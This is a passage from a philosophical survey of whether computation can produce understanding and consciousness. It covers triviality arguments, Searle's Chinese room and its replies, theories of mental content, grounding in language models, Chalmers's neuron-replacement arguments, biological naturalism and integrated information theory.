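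Lerchner concludes that computationalists have the order of explanation backwards. Computation needs symbols, symbols need concepts, and concepts need a conscious being who has formed them from experience, so computation cannot be what produces consciousness. In his view, adding cameras and robot arms does not change this, because a designer has already chosen how to turn their signals into numbers. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it was physically made of.

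The melody example has the same weakness as Putnam's rock, because it considers only a single run. To find out what the device does, we would have to change one of its voltages and see what happened next. The circuit also limits how we can group its voltages. If the next transistor responds identically to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, an engineer would be wrong to say that the circuit distinguishes them.

Lerchner's account of the mapmaker has another difficulty. To avoid putting a little reader inside the head, he says that the whole organism divides a continuous world into separate states through the physical constraints of its metabolism. But if physical constraints can do this in an animal, he needs a reason why they cannot do it in a circuit. His reason is that the animal has experience, but his argument was supposed to settle whether a circuit could have experience too.

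### Names, boundaries and levels of detail

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept Lerchner's point about symbols but deny that it applies to all computation. They propose two criteria that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for explaining consciousness.

The first, C1, is that the property must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that leaves its behaviour unchanged. They compare this to a triangle, whose angles stay the same however we draw the axes. If we swap the names "Even" and "Odd", the parity checker still changes state at one digit and not at the other, but it no longer starts in a state called "Even", because that depends on the names we chose.

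The second, C2, is that the property must depend on several variables that constrain one another, and must show up when someone intervenes on them. An intervention gives a variable a new value and lets the system carry on, whereas renaming the variable does nothing to the system. Ma and Kanai contrast three cases:

- A Hopfield network is a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. After a small disturbance it returns to the same pattern, and after a larger one it moves to a different pattern. It passes.
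- A lookup table that reproduces the network's answers fails, because it has no units that affect one another in this way.
- The bending metal strip in a thermostat meets C1 and responds reliably to changes in temperature, but it has only one variable, so it fails C2.

Meeting both criteria is not enough for consciousness, and Ma and Kanai don't think a Hopfield network is conscious. The criteria also don't define computing. The painted wheel would probably fail C2 for the same reason as the metal strip, although it does check parity.

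Ma and Kanai then separate three kinds of choice that people make when they describe a system, which they call tiers:

| Tier | What someone chooses | Example | What could show that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | Names for states | Calling 5 volts "1" or "0" | Nothing |
| ii | The system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions | Describing neurons by how often they fire or by their voltages | Interventions that do not have the predicted effects |
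| iii | The level of detail | The level at which interventions are most informative about what the system does next | The system's own responses, once the choices in tier ii are fixed |

Lerchner's argument works for tier i. To extend it to the other tiers, he needs the premise that identifying a state by what it does is as arbitrary as giving it a name. Ma and Kanai reply that, unlike a name, a claim about the effects of an intervention can be false.

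Ma and Kanai concede that the choices in tier ii depend on the scientist's theory, and that different measures could pick out different levels of detail in the same system. Other sciences depend on theory in the same way, so this does not undermine the claim that brains compute. It is a bigger problem for the claim that computation produces experience. A brain, one half of that brain, and the brain together with the body all have causal organisation, but whether there is experience, and whose it is, should not depend on which of them a scientist decides to study. Ma and Kanai would answer that the organisation is there before anyone studies it, but they still need a theory for selecting the right system.

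### Bishop and Nasuto's appeal to living bodies

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, replied to Kanai and extended Lerchner's objection to the mechanistic account. Their simplest example is a logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage means "true", similar to the gate Shagrir used against Egan.

Whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on how we label its wires, but no consistent labelling can make it compute "exactly one input is true", the function the parity checker needs. The gate's output for one combination of inputs differs from its output for the other three, while that function is true for two combinations and false for the other two. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that the number of possible readings falls as a system becomes more complex.

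Their main argument concerns multiple realisability. If a brain and a machine carry out the same computation, they share it, so it is an abstract type. Describing the mechanism in detail narrows the type but leaves it abstract. A mapmaker still has to decide which physical systems belong to it. They make the same objection to Kanai's "right" causal organisation.

This argument proves too much, because we sort many things into types, not only computations. Bishop and Nasuto believe consciousness requires a metabolism through which an organism continually produces and maintains itself. Whales and bacteria both do this, so "self-maintaining organism" is also an abstract type, and a biologist has to decide what belongs to it. If that does not make metabolism depend on an observer, sorting physical systems into types should not make computation depend on one either.

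They also argue, without mentioning observers, that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one of them had anything at stake. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat, and nothing comparable is true of an ordinary robot. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues connected to a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the researchers saw no sign of agency or understanding. This is weak evidence against computationalism, because a culture in a dish lacks the organisation of a rat's brain as well as its body, so a computationalist would also expect no agency or understanding.

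Bishop and Nasuto also rely on mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that adding parts to a machine can never gradually turn it into a living system. Even if this is right, it concerns life, so to reach a conclusion about consciousness they need the further premise that only something organised like a living thing can have experiences.

### Which kinds of computationalism the objection defeats

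The triviality arguments are strongest against Putnam's own early view, which Block and Fodor had already criticized because a machine table has too few states for all our possible thoughts. Both problems arise because the states have no parts. Fodor solved the shortage of states by building thoughts out of symbols, and Chalmers responded to the triviality arguments in a similar way, by building states out of components.

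If matching a system's states to a table after the event counts as computing, the arguments also defeat the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, because rocks would then have minds. Bishop and Nasuto use this result as a reductio of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, but the reductio works only if the computationalist accepts such a loose account of implementation.

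The literal claim that thinking is computation is still tenable if "computation" refers to causal organisation that interventions would reveal. Neuroscientists could then find the claim to be false. Classical computationalists also need to find states in the brain that combine like symbols.

One version of the objection still troubles the sufficiency claim. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) claims only that a rock implements the trace of a run over a limited time, and no longer that it implements the whole automaton. Suppose a computation produces someone's experience of tasting coffee, and another system goes through the same states for one second but has lost some wiring that it does not use during that second. On Chalmers's definition, the second system does not carry out the same computation. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that cutting an unused connection could hardly remove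 an experience.

Chalmers's reply works well for thinking. Being able to add includes being able to get other sums right, so it makes sense that unused abilities matter. It is less obvious that the taste of coffee during one second depends on what would have happened if the drink had been tea. A defender of the sufficiency claim must either accept this or find a definition of implementation that excludes rocks in some other way.

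Even if computation is objective, it may not be enough for a mind. Chalmers called his account of implementation the "easy half" of the story. The harder half is to show that mental life depends only on causal organisation, a claim he supports with a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. To conclude that no computation could produce experience, his opponents must show that experience depends on what a system is made of, or on processes at a finer level than the computation captures.

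Chandaria and colleagues explain how a computational description can leave out physical details. Many physical states correspond to one step of an algorithm, and many algorithms compute the same function, so each more abstract description discards some detail. Ma and Kanai consider it an open question whether consciousness requires particular chemical reactions, as making glucose does.

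## Whether following rules on symbols can produce understanding

Ten years before he wrote about his wall, Searle made a more famous argument. He assumed that computers follow rules on symbols, but denied that this could ever be enough for understanding.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

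### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The book identifies every symbol by its shape and tells him which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well by reading and understanding them.

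The two sets of answers look equally good from outside. But Searle understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument was directed at the claim that following formal rules on symbols is enough to produce understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do, and he did not rule out thinking in something made of other materials. He also thought the example gave no reason to believe that following formal rules contributes anything to a person's understanding of English, but he admitted he had not shown that it contributes nothing. His argument therefore leaves open that human thinking is literally computation, provided that something besides the rules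 gives the symbols their meaning.

### The premise that carries the weight

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, set the argument out formally:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough for it.
4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough for them.

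Few of Searle's critics deny his second premise, but some attack the first. Bozşahin (2018), in *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, points out that even a Turing machine needs basic operations such as moving and writing, which are actions, not symbols. Chalmers makes a similar point by parodying the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Like following a recipe, running a program is a physical process, with effects that the written program alone does not have.

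Searle can repair the premise by noting that a running program's physical effects vary with the machine, and that all the machines have in common is the formal pattern. He then needs to show that sharing this pattern is not enough for sharing a meaning, which is the third premise again. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, estimate that this premise carries 90% of the weight of the conclusion.

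Searle calls the third premise a logical truth, and there is a good argument for it. The rule that takes a machine from L&C to L works whatever L stands for, so the rule can't be what makes L stand for the lamp being on. Searle similarly imagines getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. He says nothing in the shuffling of symbols favours one reading over another.

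The Churchlands think Searle assumed what he needed to prove, because classical AI researchers hypothesised that a sufficiently organised pattern of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would have meaning. They compare him to a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and declares the theory refuted. The magnet does produce waves, but a hand moves it about 10^15 times too slowly for them to be visible.

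Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical powers, which scientists could investigate, whereas the only power of a symbol as such is to bring about the next step in the program. This is a fair reason to doubt that symbols will turn out to produce meaning as waves turned out to be light. But the Churchlands' main point doesn't depend on symbols producing meaning. The critic wrongly concluded that there was no light because he couldn't notice any, and Searle's story similarly relies on our inability to notice any understanding. Searle doesn't need the story to support his third premise if that premise really is a logical truth.

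### The whole system

The most common reply is that Searle in the room is like one component of a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that if we say that any system that turns inputs into outputs understands, we may have to say that his stomach does too.

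Part of a person can do something that the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland's example is that parts of the brain solve equations when we catch a ball, though we couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that the room's answers aren't Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese what the room had for breakfast, the reply won't describe Searle's breakfast. A larger rule book might also handle questions in Korean, and give answers with different memories and opinions from the Chinese ones. If anyone understands these questions, there seem to be two people who do, and neither is Searle.

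The systems reply is a strong objection to the step from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing in the room does". But it leaves the question open, because it gives no reason to think that anything in the room does understand. Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that something did.

### A robot with senses

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one. Perhaps a computer would understand the word if it controlled a robot that could see, move and pick things up. Searle thought this reply gave up the view he was attacking, because it adds connections with the outside world to the rules. He also thought it failed. Suppose that, without knowing it, he sits inside the robot, receives some symbols from its camera and sends out others that move its arms. He would still understand only the rule book.

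Fodor accepted in 1980 that the program alone was not enough, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot. He argued that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, but that another sort might be right. In 1991 Fodor changed his mind and argued that the man isn't running the program, since in a true implementation each symbol must cause the next without anyone in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms. Fodor's first reply was better, because a man who follows every rule correctly seems to be carrying out the program.

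Bishop and Nasuto have recently defended Searle. A robot's sensors turn light into voltages and then into numbers, and the program works only on the numbers, so they think the program is as cut off from the world as the man in the room. But the eye also turns light into nerve signals, and the cells deep inside the brain receive only those signals. If conversion at the senses cut a program off from the world, it would cut those cells off too. Their defence therefore depends on their further claim that an animal, unlike a robot, has something at stake.

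Many philosophers now favour some version of the robot reply, although there is no consensus about the argument as a whole. The reply requires computationalists to concede that meaning depends on more than the program. A supporter of the literal claim can accept this, and Fodor himself thought that symbols get their meaning from their relations to the world.

### A simulated brain

Others suggested a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining the man turning valves on a system of water pipes according to the rule book. Each connection between pipes matches one between neurons, and the correct answers come out at the end. Searle found it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He said the simulation would copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

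In the original story, Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese. In the water-pipe version, the man's ignorance matters less, because nobody expects an individual brain cell to understand Chinese either. The objection then rests on a feeling that plumbing can't think, and the Churchlands distrust such feelings about systems of this size. Searle had also imagined a gymnasium full of people acting as a network. The Churchlands calculated that matching the brain's 10^11 neurons, with 10^3 connections each, would take at least 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They thought we should presume that such a network would think if anyone did assemble it.

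The Churchlands agreed with Searle that a classical program was unlikely to think, but only because it computes in the wrong way. Searle replied that one man working step by step can carry out any computation that a network does in parallel. This reply works only if thinking depends solely on which computation is carried out, and the Churchlands could say that it also depends on organising the computation as the brain does.

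Pylyshyn imagined replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in the same way. If Searle is right, he said, you would probably keep talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, but he would need to explain what had changed, even though nothing you said would reveal the difference.

### What a frog's fly detector means

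The replies would be more convincing with an account of how a physical state comes to mean something without anyone interpreting it. There are three main kinds of theory about this. On causal theories, a state means whatever reliably causes it. On teleological theories, its meaning depends on its biological function. On role theories, its meaning depends on its connections with other states, so a "kiwi" symbol means what it does partly because of its links to "bird" and "flightless".

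When something small and dark moves past a frog, it triggers an inner state that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Bergman describes three possible meanings for this state: "fly", "food", or "small dark moving thing". A stray pellet from a BB gun might also trigger it, though nobody thinks the state means "pellet".

This is a problem for the simplest causal theory, which says that a state means whatever triggers it. The frog's state would then mean "fly or pellet or anything else that triggers it", and the frog could never be wrong. Fodor's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was to ask which causes depend on which others. On a dark night a cow might make you think "horse", but only because horses make you think it and the cow looks like one. Horses would still make you think "horse" if cows never did. So the thought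 means "horse", and applying it to the cow is a mistake.

Flies and pellets trigger the frog's state only because small dark moving things do. If flies turned white, they would no longer trigger it, but other small dark moving things still would. Fodor's theory therefore implies that the state means "small dark moving thing", and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error.

A teleological theory starts from why frogs have the state at all. Their ancestors survived because the things that triggered it were usually nutritious. Ruth Millikan concludes that it means "frog food", since the frog's digestion benefits only if food is there. Karen Neander, who also bases meaning on function, concludes that it means "small dark moving thing", because that is what the detector evolved to respond to. The three readings count different events as mistakes:

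| What triggers the state | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small dark beetle the frog can eat | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

On every reading the state can be wrong, and nobody outside the frog decides when it is. This is an answer to Searle's claim that formal symbols have no meaning unless someone gives them one, but there is no agreed way to choose between the columns. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that earlier theories can't solve this problem and proposes a new one. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that none of the available theories picks out contents as precise as those we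 attribute to mental representations. Precision may matter less for frogs than for people, who can tell a fly from a pellet in many ways.

Neither theory requires nerve cells. A robot with a camera and a similar detector would meet Fodor's condition. On a teleological theory, the robot's states might have only the functions its designer intended. Fred Dretske thought most machines lack the right history for real beliefs. But a robot could start with random connections and keep those that helped it reach its charger. One of its states would then have a function because of what the state had done for the robot, not because of how anyone interpreted it.

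If either theory is right, Searle's third premise may be true without much weakening computationalism. Rules on symbols don't by themselves fix what the symbols mean, but a computer that acts in the world has more than rules. Searle didn't accept such theories. He held that a state truly means something only if it could become conscious, so for him the frog example would settle nothing unless frogs are conscious. Dennett thinks Searle confuses having a meaning with being aware of it.

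Rapaport denies the third premise. He argues that people never compare a word directly with a hamburger, but connect it with the images and concepts that hamburgers have produced in them. These are inner items too, and rules on form can link one inner item to another. This is a plausible account of how understanding works from the inside, but it does not explain what makes the inner image an image of hamburgers. A rich network of these links does limit what the image could be of. Searle's chess reading would be hard to keep up over thousands of questions, for the same reason that it is hard to find a working mileage counter in a rock.

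### Whether meaning does any work

Even if the frog's state does mean "food", its form alone, or whatever physical feature the nerves respond to, seems to be enough to move the tongue. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that meaning therefore has no place in a scientific explanation of behaviour. What a state can cause depends on its intrinsic properties, whereas its meaning depends on its history and surroundings. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a frog, the copy's detector would mean nothing on a teleological theory, because it has no history, yet the copy would catch flies just as well. Stich proposed a psychology of pure syntax, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he later changed his views on some of these questions.

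Fodor's reply, that manipulating symbols is how meaningful thoughts have their effects, relies on the idea that psychology has laws about meanings. For example, people who want to stay dry and believe an umbrella will keep them dry tend to take one. This is a law about what people want and believe, much as geology has a law that rivers wear away soft rock faster than hard rock. The hardness of the rock matters even though grains of sand do the wearing, and for Fodor the meanings of thoughts matter even though they have their effects through symbol manipulation.

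The answer works only if form and meaning correspond closely enough that people with the same beliefs usually have symbols that behave alike. Sometimes they don't, as when Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although they were the same woman. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor treated such cases as exceptions, and thought that people whose plans succeed usually know the facts their success depends on. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) don't object to the project, but argue that some of the difficulties Fodor saw in it are not difficulties.

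Dretske offered another answer in 1988. Meaning doesn't move the tongue, but it can explain why the state is connected to the tongue. Suppose a toad snaps at a bee, gets stung, and from then on avoids anything striped. The inner state that responds to stripes now makes the toad hold back, and it came to do so because stripes went with stings. The swamp frog's connections are a matter of luck. This account fits computationalism well, because the rules can respond only to form while meaning explains why the brain has those rules. It is harder to apply to a thought that someone has for the first time, because that thought hasn't yet shaped any connections.

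### What fluent machines change

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room on the grounds that a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was science fiction. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, have made that objection obsolete. But they don't refute Searle, since he assumed that the answers would be perfect. They don't support him either, because nobody has shown that they fail to grasp meaning without relying on the disputed premise that following rules on symbols can't by itself produce understanding.

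What language models output about their own understanding doesn't help settle the question. The encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room reports that in 2024 ChatGPT produced a claim to understand English and, minutes later, a denial that it truly understood anything. The text it learned from contains both opinions, so it can produce either one.

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a computer could be about things in the world instead of only being connected to other symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask the same about the lists of numbers inside a language model. They distinguish five things people mean by "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, or being about something.

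Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on causal and teleological theories to argue that some language models could refer to things in the world. People who were in contact with the world wrote the text that models learn from, so the patterns in it carry information about the world. That may not be enough, because predicting text only gives a model's states the function of tracking text. But developers also train many models on people's judgements of their answers. If the judges reward true answers, some inner states may persist because they track facts, much as the frog's detector persisted because it tracked food. They also conclude that cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things in the world.

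But the frog problem also arises here. Judges can only reward answers that seem true to them, so a state might have the function of tracking what is true, what sounds plausible or what judges like. These differ whenever a judge makes a mistake, just as a pellet is a small dark moving thing but not food. Researchers could test this by changing the inner state and seeing whether the model's answers follow the facts or the judges' errors, but the test would persuade only someone who already accepts that function can determine meaning.

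Another objection is that Searle's kind of understanding is irrelevant. If a machine without it could use language as well as people in every situation, understanding would make no difference to behaviour, and it is hard to see why evolution would have favoured it. Searle reasonably replies that many kinds of pump could move blood, but evolution still produced hearts, because hearts were what it had to work with. Understanding could likewise be how brains use language, even if machines do it another way.

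## Whether the right computation is enough for conscious experience

Even if a machine could understand Chinese, it might have no experiences. Davenport and other computational functionalists think carrying out the right computation would be enough for experience. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) treats consciousness as a "substrate-free functional property" of computational systems that can perceive their own perceiving.

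Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish versions of computational functionalism that require only the right outputs from those, such as Chalmers's, that also require the right steps. They add that computational functionalism differs from the claim that digital computers could be conscious. Someone might think that computation is enough for experience but has to be analogue, or that computation is not enough but some digital machines have whatever else experience requires.

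### A nation organised like a brain

In 1978 Ned Block asked readers to imagine the people of China interacting as the parts of a brain do. If organisation is enough for experience, the population as a whole could have a headache, in addition to any headaches its members had. Block found such a group mind too bizarre to believe in.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it is just as hard to see why 100 billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. Each side can keep appealing to its own intuitions, so he offers an argument that he hopes will decide between them.

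### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have exactly the same kinds of experience. A functional organisation is a pattern of components whose states depend on one another and on inputs. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks describing every neuron is probably enough. He proposes the principle as a law of nature, so he can accept that a functional copy without experience is conceivable.

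To test the principle, suppose that it is false, and that a silicon copy of your brain would have no experience at all. Then:

1. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. They go on until only chips are left. Your organisation stays the same throughout, and so does your behaviour.
2. You had experiences at the start and have none at the end, so they either vanished at one step or faded over many.
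3. If they vanished at one step, a single neuron made the difference between a rich experience and nothing. Chalmers knows of no law of nature with a jump like that.
4. If they faded, then someone partway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences.
5. Joe still behaves and judges exactly as you would, so he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences, although his reasoning is in perfect order.

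In Chalmers's thought experiment, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experiences have probably not faded, and that the silicon copy has them too.

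Searle instead imagined that as chips replaced your neurons, you would feel yourself going blind and want to cry out, but would hear your own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in your brain could account for this horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in someone enjoying the game, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips.

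Step 3 may be weaker than it looks. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) warn against assuming that abrupt changes can come only from abrupt causes. The fingers in Kelso's experiments, for example, switch patterns when the metronome speeds up only slightly. Chalmers had considered such systems and pointed out that they still pass through intermediate states. But the fingers cannot stay in those states, so perhaps nobody could remain in Joe's condition for long. Still, speeding up the metronome changes how the fingers move, while swapping neurons for chips changes nothing that anyone could detect apart from any change in experience, so a sudden loss of experience would still be very strange.

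### Red to blue and back

The silicon copy might have different experiences from yours, such as blue where you experience red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because someone partway through the replacement would have experiences between red and blue and need not be wrong about how vivid or varied they were. Chalmers has a separate argument against this possibility.

Suppose surgeons replace your brain with chips a tenth at a time, and a ripe tomato looks red to you at the start and blue at the end. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so at least one stage must make a difference large enough to notice. For that stage, the surgeons leave the neurons in place, install the matching chips beside them, and add a switch that connects one set or the other to the rest of your brain. Each time they flip the switch, the colour you experience changes. Yet you notice nothing,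 however hard you look, because the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

He admits that the argument may not rule out tiny differences, such as a change from dark red to a slightly darker red. He also avoids replacing half the brain at once, since a critic could then say that the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier colour to compare with the present one.

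### The premise that critics reject

Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia arguments both assume that a rational person who is paying attention can't be badly wrong about their own experience or miss a large change in it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this. He finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same.

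The neuroscientist Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that Block also objected in 2019 that the argument begs the question. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without their experiencing the change, and cites research in which people failed to notice large changes in front of them. That research is weak evidence against Chalmers, whose premise covers only people who are attending to the thing that changes.

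The greater difficulty is that Chalmers's set-up guarantees that nobody will notice, because noticing would require the brain to do something different and the chips ensure that it doesn't. Chalmers himself says there is no point in performing the experiment, because we know the person will report a constant red. But the person would say this whether or not the colour had changed, so the report could not be evidence for either side. The premise has to rest on everyday life, in which people are mostly right about what they experience. Since all these people have brains made of neurons, their accuracy tells us little about what happens when the material changes and the organisation doesn't.

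Chalmers has a better reason for keeping the premise. The molecules in our brains change all the time. If a change of material could alter our experiences without our noticing, the colours we experience might be changing now. An opponent could answer that experience depends on something those changes don't affect, such as neurons being alive, but would then have to explain why being alive matters to experience.

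### The case for living things

Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

He first doubts that chips could do the same job as neurons. Some neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that silicon replacements would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Another study found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so neurons signal partly to stay healthy. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that differences like these would change how the whole system behaves. If the behaviour changes, Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think the experience stays the same.

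Chalmers can reply that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation. But as Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle could be true even if nothing without neurons or similar cells is conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. To conclude from the principle that a computer could be conscious, a computationalist also has to show that the organisation that matters is coarse enough for silicon to copy.

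Like Chirimuuta, Seth thinks it unlikely that the brain's activity can be separated from its chemistry, because evolution had no reason to keep them separate. His footnotes describe the same effect in silicon. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the configurations relied on how far components were from the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. So selection can tie a process to its material even in something that isn't alive. This fits the objection in Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

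Measurement can partly address this issue. A description is "closed" if adding finer detail doesn't improve its predictions. For example, once we know that the parity checker's painted wheel is in Odd, knowing its exact angle doesn't improve our predictions. Seth suggests applying measures of closure to brains to find out how far we can describe their activity without the finer detail.

Seth also explains why he thinks life matters. In his view, perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its signals. The brain also makes such guesses about the body, mainly to control it. Blood pressure, for example, has to rise when we stand up, or we would faint. Seth connects these guesses with emotions, which feel good or bad because they concern how well the body is doing. The need to stay alive extends to every cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. Seth draws on the free energy principle,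 according to which living things resist disorder by reducing a quantity that they can estimate from their own signals. Under some assumptions, this amounts to reducing prediction errors. The same kind of process would then run from single cells up to conscious feelings, and the material would matter at every level.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but calls his reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn". One reason to agree is that machines can also reduce prediction errors. Seth's account may explain why our experiences are so closely tied to staying alive, but it doesn't follow that only living things could have experiences. Seth says that his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism.

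### The same program with a different experience

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a different reason to doubt that computation is enough. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi.

Suppose two lamps are wired so that each switches every second to the state the other was just in. A lamp's own state doesn't predict its next one, but the state of the pair does, so cutting the wires loses information that only the pair had. If each lamp instead kept its own state, cutting the wires would lose nothing. For larger networks, phi measures roughly how much of this information is lost under the least damaging cut.

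A laptop could simulate the first pair of lamps perfectly, but phi depends on physical wiring, and the laptop's wiring stays the same whichever program it runs. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that a stored-program computer can be functionally equivalent to another system and still, according to the theory, differ from it in experience. On this theory, a silicon machine wired like a brain could be conscious while a computer running a perfect simulation of the same brain was not.

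Integrated information theorists can therefore accept Chalmers's chips, provided the chips keep the brain's wiring. They disagree with him about a later step, in which he replaces the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's jobs and keep written records until one person does everything, much as in Searle's Chinese room. He thinks the experience survives as long as the causal organisation does. On integrated information theory, the experience should change or disappear as the jobs are combined, because fewer and fewer separate parts act on one another. Yet the system would go on making the same judgements about its experience, so the theory also has to reject Chalmers's premise.

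### Machinery that never moves

The painted wheel counts as checking parity only because it would also have responded correctly to other strings, whereas experience seems to depend only on what actually happens. Maudlin's argument about unused connections relies on this difference. He used an imaginary machine called Olympia, but the argument can be made more simply with the parity checker.

When the wheel reads 1101, it goes through Even, Odd, Even, Even and Odd. A music-box drum with pins in the right places could go through the same sequence, but it would do so whatever the digits were, so it does not check parity. If we add spare painted wheels that take over as soon as the digits differ from 1101, the whole machine gives the right answer for every string, so it seems to check parity. But when the string is 1101, the spares never move, and the machine does exactly what the drum did alone.

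This is not a problem when the computation is parity. But if the computation were enough for the experience of tasting coffee, the machine with the spares would taste it and the bare drum would not. A computational functionalist must therefore either deny that experience depends only on what actually happens or change the account of what it takes to compute.

Colin Klein took the second course in 2008, proposing that whether a machine computes depends on the dispositions of its active parts, not its idle ones. Sugar is soluble because of its own structure, whatever is around it. Similarly, the painted wheel responds to each digit because of how its lever works, and it would still be computing on 1101 if someone removed a part it needed only for other strings. The drum never responds to the digits, so it does not compute, and adding spares doesn't change that. This seems right about the drum,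 but it oddly implies that the machine with the spares, which answers every string correctly, would not be computing when the string was 1101.

The other course is to accept that experience depends on what could have happened, as integrated information theorists already do. Their theory concerns a network's power to influence itself, so a neuron that is silent but could have fired can contribute to an experience, while one that a drug has disabled cannot. If they are right, Maudlin's argument loses its main premise. But this is easier to believe of a silent neuron in a working brain than of an unused part attached to a machine that replays a fixed sequence.

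### Testing two theories on people

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the largest direct test of two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory. The second descends from Bernard Baars's idea that many specialised processes in the brain compete unconsciously for access to a shared workspace. On this view, information becomes conscious when it gains access and the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. A computational functionalist can use this sort of theory, since a computer could also have a workspace.

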